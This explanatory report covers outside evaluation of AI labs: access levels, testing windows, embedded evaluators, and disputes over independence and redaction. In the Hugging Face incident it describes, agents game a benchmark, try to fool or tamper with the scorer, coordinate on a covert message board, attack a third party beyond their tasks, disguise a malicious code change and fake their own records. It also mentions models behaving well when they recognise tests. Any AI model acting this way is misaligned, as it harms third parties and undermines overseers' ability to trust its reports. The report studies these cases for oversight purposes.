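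Access that falls between black-box and white-box is often called grey-box. One example is access to log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who runs the prompt 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, she can calculate the probability of that exact wording directly, but she has to think of the wording first.

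White-box access includes activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to spot lies told by four open-weight language models, and measured how often a detector rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply. Guessing would give 50%. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the detectors averaged 90%. Adding the activations from one layer raised this to 98%, and with those activations, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 92%. Using more layers barely improved the scores.

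However, the detectors were much worse at spotting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Even with full access and the most data, their average fell from 99% to 67%. Activations from a single layer could therefore be very useful to a tester, but even full access gives little assurance about forms of deception nobody has anticipated.

Testers can also use a model's internals to run experiments. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being tested to see whether it would behave worse, and outsiders can't repeat this with ordinary API access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) proposes that developers give outside evaluators access equivalent to what their own testers used, unless the developers can show it's unnecessary.

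### Documents and computing budget

METR's September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a tester can depend on background information. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could never have run 212 benchmarks itself in its ten business days, but it had to trust the company's figures. It said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

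Testers can check a company's claims better if they also see its full test reports and transcripts. These might show, for example, that a model failed because its developer had set up the test badly. Information about the training data can suggest which dangerous subjects the model was trained on, and details of the safeguards can show where to attack them.

A model that fails a test might succeed with a larger computing budget. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe a score that is still rising with the budget as a lower bound. A tester whose usage is capped at 10 million tokens could not tell how much higher the score would go.

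### Three levels of access under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify the details. It allows companies to meet its standards through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each of these three options.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
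|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model | Black-box access to checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with visible reasoning and the option to turn classifiers off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Full access to activations and classifiers, more flexible fine-tuning |
| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards, statements about internal results | Detailed testing methods, settings used in deployment | Detailed contents of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
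| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

With Level 1 access, the evaluator in the biology example could test the model with its safeguards on and off. She would need Level 2 to fine-tune it, and Level 3 to search its activations for signs of deliberate failure.

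The levels are the researchers' interpretation, and they caution that following best practice or even the state of the art may not be enough to comply with the Code. They think companies could clearly provide Level 2 already, because developers had offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities before. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

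Apollo Research argues for a higher standard in tests of loss of control, including deception. It says the state of the art already requires access to activations, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. If the EU agreed, a company that offered only Level 2 could fail to meet the Code. Apollo has an interest in deeper access because it carries out such evaluations, but the lie-detection results support its case, at least for access to one layer.

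### How long testers had

The Code's guideline for most tests is at least 20 business days, or four weeks. According to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, substantially new systems often require that long. The times below come from miclchen, except the figure for Mythos 5.1, which comes from Anthropic's system card.

| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
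| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
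| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

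GPT-4o's red teamers are the only testers in the table who clearly had more than four weeks, and OpenAI gave them successive versions of the model as it changed. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release but spent three weeks on the evaluation. None of the models in the table released since the Code came out in July 2025 clearly meets the guideline. That doesn't prove a breach, because the guideline covers "most" cases and the Code exempts some models from outside testing. Developers often don't disclose how long testers had, so these releases may not be typical.

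The published figures only partly support testers' claim to Axios in July 2026 that testing windows had shrunk. UK AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024. Regular testers sometimes get no access before release. UK AISI had none to Mythos 5.1, although it tested GPT-6 Astra at around the same time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

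Charnock and colleagues point out that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Evaluators then have to rely on existing tests, which may miss a new ability. Preparing better tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

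*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes making the wait compulsory. A developer would file a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait at least ten days before using the model internally for anything except safety testing. The fingerprint could also help the auditor check that the company used the same weights it had tested. It wouldn't reveal a change to the classifiers around the model, the kind of change UK AISI couldn't check for GPT-5.5.

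### The case for limits, and the replies

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An outsider with deep access could steal a model's weights or work out how the company built it, and even log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including model theft, stolen login details and accidental leaks. The report, which Google supported, came out of workshops run by the British defence think tank RUSI. Even without access to a model's internals, a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

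Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry trade secrets from one to another. Supervising them takes staff time and may delay a launch. A longer test can become less relevant if the developer keeps changing the model during testing.

Security measures can reduce many of these risks. Testers can fine-tune a model or examine some of its internals through a controlled connection while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can give testers temporary accounts, log what they do and show them only what they need. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, may eventually allow deeper checks without exposing either side's secrets, but they're still cumbersome. Charnock and colleagues note that companies in other industries already manage outside inspections with similar controls, and that a common standard would save time negotiating terms.

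Testers can sometimes make up for limited access with more data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues found that these mattered more than access to the model's internals for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But detectors that saw only the final answers did no better than chance at telling whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different question, however much data they had.

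Security is a strong reason to withhold weights but a weak reason to give testers three days instead of twenty, since they can use the same controlled connection throughout. Cost and the launch schedule are more plausible reasons for the shorter period. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary, and he attributed the short windows and limited connections to that.

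OpenAI's 2026 playbook also strengthens the case for better access. It advises evaluators to use the strongest setup a capable user or attacker would have, and calls avoidable failures to draw out a model's abilities "a measurement failure". It also asks them to check for refusals, faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating. Such checks can change a result greatly. When METR stopped counting successes achieved by cheating, its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to 6. The advice is good, but following it takes time and computing power, and the playbook doesn't promise evaluators a minimum of either.

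## Evaluators working inside the companies

Outside testers used to work mostly from their own offices, with the models and documents a developer chose to send them. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, think an evaluator should see what an employee doing a similar risk assessment or a senior alignment researcher would see.

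Some industries already have inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors have legal authority, whereas the evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 were there because the companies invited them.

### Why go inside

Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators in September 2026. Its argument starts from the same premise as METR's case for earlier testing, that serious harm can happen before a company releases a model. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test at OpenAI. This premise supports testing earlier, but not necessarily from inside the company, because a developer can give outsiders a remote connection to an internal model.

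The argument for putting evaluators inside companies depends more on the premise that some of the danger comes from the company's own systems and habits. The same model is riskier at a company whose monitoring misses some of its agents, or whose staff ignore alarms. In a March 2026 pilot, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring agents and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about.

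Instead of hosting evaluators, a developer could send them documents or build a copy of its monitoring system for them to attack. Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the copy matched the real system, which changes all the time. They also concede that evaluators on site may not see everything, because employees may censor themselves around visitors or move sensitive discussions to channels the visitors can't read.

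The last premise, that a test of the finished model can't reveal these dangers, is too strong, because misbehaviour in a test still reveals something. But such a test doesn't show how well a company watches its agents, and a model kept for internal use may never go through a pre-release test. The model may also recognise the test and behave well. That can
 happen with evaluators inside the company too, but they have a chance to look at other evidence, such as records of what the model did during ordinary work.

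Evaluators who work inside a company may overhear secrets unrelated to their assessment, which adds to the developer's usual risks from deep access. Companies can require them to wait before joining a competitor, which is sometimes more than they require of their own staff. Legal exposure is harder to avoid. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant, and an evaluator's findings could end up in court the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take that risk.

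### The Frontier Risk Report

Before any company had promised permanent access, METR tried assessing four of them together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

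METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence around three questions used in criminal investigations: whether the agents had the means, whether they might have a motive, and whether the company's safeguards would leave them an opportunity.

METR concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected them to get substantially better at making one robust within months.

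METR assessed whole companies on a date unrelated to any release, rather than testing one model just before its launch, and tentatively planned to do it again in late 2026. But most of the work was not embedded. METR could test the models itself, but it had to rely on the companies' own accounts for much of what it knew about their monitoring. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so the public can't tell whether others started and dropped out.

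The attack on Hugging Face came four months after the assessment ended. The agents organised it without OpenAI's knowledge, though it was not quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them itself.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises. They reached an agreement on 29 July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days.

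They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The others resemble questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

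OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It did not let the researchers assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also couldn't examine how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it fitted a wider pattern, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains, the public had to rely on OpenAI's report for the days before and after the attack. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

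Within those limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including their reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system meant for downloading software. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

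Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also read their records to check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool or tamper with the scorer. One agent assigned much of this work. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently more to find out how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records contained faked commands, though as far as the researchers could see, these were all small experiments.

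Staying on site beyond the planned two days gave the researchers a much stronger basis for their conclusions. At first they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps in drafts of their report, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The researchers then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that they had records for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

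Many records ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

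The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the list METR had published of what a thorough investigation needs. OpenAI provided the interviews and nearly complete records, but did not let the researchers run the main model involved, an internal one, to see whether it would repeat the behaviour. The researchers also did not search the training data for similar incidents. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not explain why OpenAI had ended up with a model that would do it.

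One commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comment seems to describe the limits fairly. But METR learned things about the attack that no test of a finished model would have shown, and OpenAI gave it access before finishing its own investigation.

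### The autumn arrangements

Before the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised "employee-like" access in September, evaluators had worked inside each company only once, and briefly. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September, and in October it named METR and SecureBio as evaluators too. It was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

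| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | The models, safety practices and risk management | Six people, ongoing |
| Anthropic | Accenture | The models, their alignment and their safeguards | A team led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months |
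| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); later, probably, its monitoring | Two assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Interpretability researchers |

Accenture's part involves the most money. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. METR's access is described in the most detail. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given METR's team company equipment and a workspace.

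METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the October announcement, but METR had started it under the terms that preceded this new access and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

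At OpenAI, the questions are narrower and easier to check. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control, that models won't do so even under demanding tests, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo plans one report on training and another on the remaining claims. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on.

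Goodfire's work is harder to call an assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, which seems right. The work may still make the models safer, but it tells the public less about whether OpenAI's safety claims are true.

### How employee-like is the access?

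Three days before OpenAI's announcement, Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access in one of the pilots "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access."

Under the terms of its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce's staff may use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' reasoning. They may also review selected alignment tests, many records from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's case for safety. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

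Apollo Research also chose a cautious name for its arrangement, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced with "scoped rules of access". Its evaluators may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reported that if anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. That requirement would probably put off an engineer worried about something management has dismissed, whom evaluators would especially want to hear from.

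Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

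Even if Ahmad's description is true, the access may not be like an employee's. A visiting evaluator can see a very sensitive document and still not know which other documents to ask for. Employees learn that from colleagues, meetings and messages, and OpenAI's terms are strictest about conversations and messages.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to putting evaluators inside the company. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gives METR's team roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff and encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. How well this works will depend on whether employees do talk to METR, which the terms alone can't guarantee.

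Even full employee-like access is limited, because companies also keep things from their own staff. OpenAI's researchers also could not use the model that METR was unable to run during the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

### GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations in September, before most of these terms were known. They want evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors its agents, what restrictions stop those agents from doing harm, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots are strongest on alignment, which Apollo, METR and Transluce will all examine in different ways. METR has also tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to do so again. None of the four pilots focuses mainly on the restrictions on agents, even though the July attack began with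 agents getting around them. Anthropic gave METR a broad enough remit to cover all three areas.

Evaluators working inside a company should have the same access as comparable staff, and the company should give its reasons when it refuses a request. On paper, Anthropic meets the first condition and OpenAI does not. Transluce's published terms also don't require OpenAI to explain a refusal.

GovAI's researchers also want assessments to be continuous, because a company's models, tools and monitoring can all change within weeks of an evaluator leaving. METR's presence at Anthropic is ongoing. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have end dates, though Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. Until continuous work is possible, Charnock and colleagues would accept regular reviews that last as long as the evidence requires, with extra ones after serious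 incidents. They warn against letting the developer choose the timing, because it might invite evaluators only when it expects good results. OpenAI's July invitation is a counterexample, since it came after one of the worst incidents in the company's history.

Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months would keep up that pace, while Transluce plans a single report at the end of its pilot. Evaluators should also avoid significant commercial ties to the company they assess. Transluce, like METR, takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessment. Accenture does not meet this standard, because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

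Finally, a senior employee should be responsible for responding to the findings, and serious disputes should go to the board or a similar body. OpenAI's pilot with Transluce does well on disputes, because Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the full, unredacted report. But Charnock and colleagues also want the company to reply publicly, state which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then report on its progress. Transluce's terms include no such promise, so OpenAI could read the report and make no changes.

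## Independence and control over what is published

An outside tester can be independent of a developer in some ways and dependent on it in others. METR takes no money from Anthropic, for example, but Anthropic can stop METR from publishing its evidence. Independence depends on who chooses the tester, who pays, who sets the questions, who employs the staff before and after the test, and who decides what is published. The table leaves out employment, which varies from person to person.

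| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Accenture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The developer, except when METR tests public models uninvited | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Anthropic |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee but accepts free computing | Apollo has investors; OpenAI's general policy is to offer assessors a fee | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Anthropic |
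| Who sets the questions | METR, within the access the developer allows | Apollo tests four safety claims within OpenAI's access rules | Transluce, within an agreed review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Anthropic and Accenture agreed on the areas to cover |
| Who controls publication | METR writes the report; the developer can redact it | Apollo writes the report; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can ask for redactions | Anthropic probably has to approve reports, as it does with new evaluators |

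In all the arrangements inside the companies, the developer chose the tester and can drop one it finds too harsh, even if the tester refuses a fee. Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic does have that power, but it has tolerated some criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. It is still unknown how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called one of its models too dangerous to use.

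Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Its payments to Accenture are hard to reconcile with that standard. A firm as large as Accenture can afford to lose one client, but the team doing the work may depend on the contract. Apollo builds products for monitoring AI agents, so it might gain customers by finding that developers' own monitoring is weak. Its commercial interests therefore don't all favour leniency.

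Personal ties are harder to remove than fees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside. Few people know how to test frontier models, and some of them learned at the labs, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave fewer competent testers, but an evaluator can still keep individual staff off particular assessments.

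Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI can screen the evaluators for conflicts of interest. It has much more reason to reject someone with ties to a competitor than someone who hopes to work at OpenAI.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The standard covers the evaluator's access, its independence and how openly it can report. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot in its final report.

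Transluce has promised only to document the conditions of its evaluations against a standard, not to meet that standard. This would still make evaluations easier for readers to compare, because the reports would cover the same details about money, access and redactions. An evaluator that alone refuses to work below the minimum may lose the job to another. If most good evaluators refused, a developer would have more trouble finding an undemanding one.

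### What the companies wanted to control

In September 2026 Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one lab would take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

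The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on a single developer. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody there could use inside access to compare the two.

Both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, Reuters' sources said, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Stan (2026) summarises the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators say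 when it had made large cuts.

Anthropic's reply is a more accurate description of how it acted than of what its contracts allowed. A week later, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had held the right to veto their review of its Risk Report altogether. It hadn't used the veto or redacted anything, and METR had changed only some wording and methodological details, not its conclusions. Anthropic has no such veto over the risk analyses METR produces under the newer October arrangement, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported.

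OpenAI had also started from a stricter position. Sample contract terms it published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. One excerpt defined confidential information to include the terms of the agreement and all the work an evaluator produced for OpenAI, so an evaluator bound by it would have needed permission to tell readers what restrictions it had worked under.

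### The terms Transluce and Apollo accepted

Transluce and Apollo can now describe those restrictions publicly. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. If the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions, Transluce can say so.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. If that model were far more deceptive than anything on the market, the board committee that receives the unredacted report would learn about it, but the public would not. This is a serious restriction, because the danger from internal models is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies.

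Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. The condition gives Apollo grounds to object if OpenAI tries to hide a result only because it is embarrassing, but weaker grounds if the result is also confidential.

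Apollo also has to treat what employees tell it differently from what it finds in documents. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of a true statement.

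Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Readers therefore know in advance that an inconclusive report may reflect poor access. Apollo might have needed OpenAI's permission to disclose these limits under the 2025 definition of confidential information.

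### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

The biggest test of an evaluator's right to say that a redaction mattered came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than companies and governments can prepare.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR therefore relied on Anthropic's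 measurements.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

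METR also tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments that needed a day or two of coding, but now tested far more ideas with AI's help. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

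In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the company may not produce better models 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait days for a training run.

### What readers can check

Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can still look at the benchmark trend, see how much it depends on the method of analysis, and compare Anthropic with other developers. From that evidence alone, they could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had sped up by anything from very little to almost threefold.

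METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have made the estimate much more precise. That evidence probably matters more for judging what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), so readers have to take the most worrying part of the forecast largely on trust.

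METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the secrecy a bigger problem, because other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

The public still learned some things it wouldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private report that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR used figures from the report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

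METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the review.

### When the secret is the evidence

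Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. The argument is about safety as well as profit, because publishing a method that helps every developer move faster would also help careless ones. A company that couldn't protect its secrets would also be less likely to let evaluators in, and METR would have had much less to report.

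In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, others can tell which evaluators are good, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that redactions make complete transparency impossible.

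The two positions are easy to reconcile when the secret is not itself evidence of risk. METR can withhold a customer's name, for example, without weakening a finding about deception. But a secret can also be evidence of risk, as someone with knowledge of the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters.

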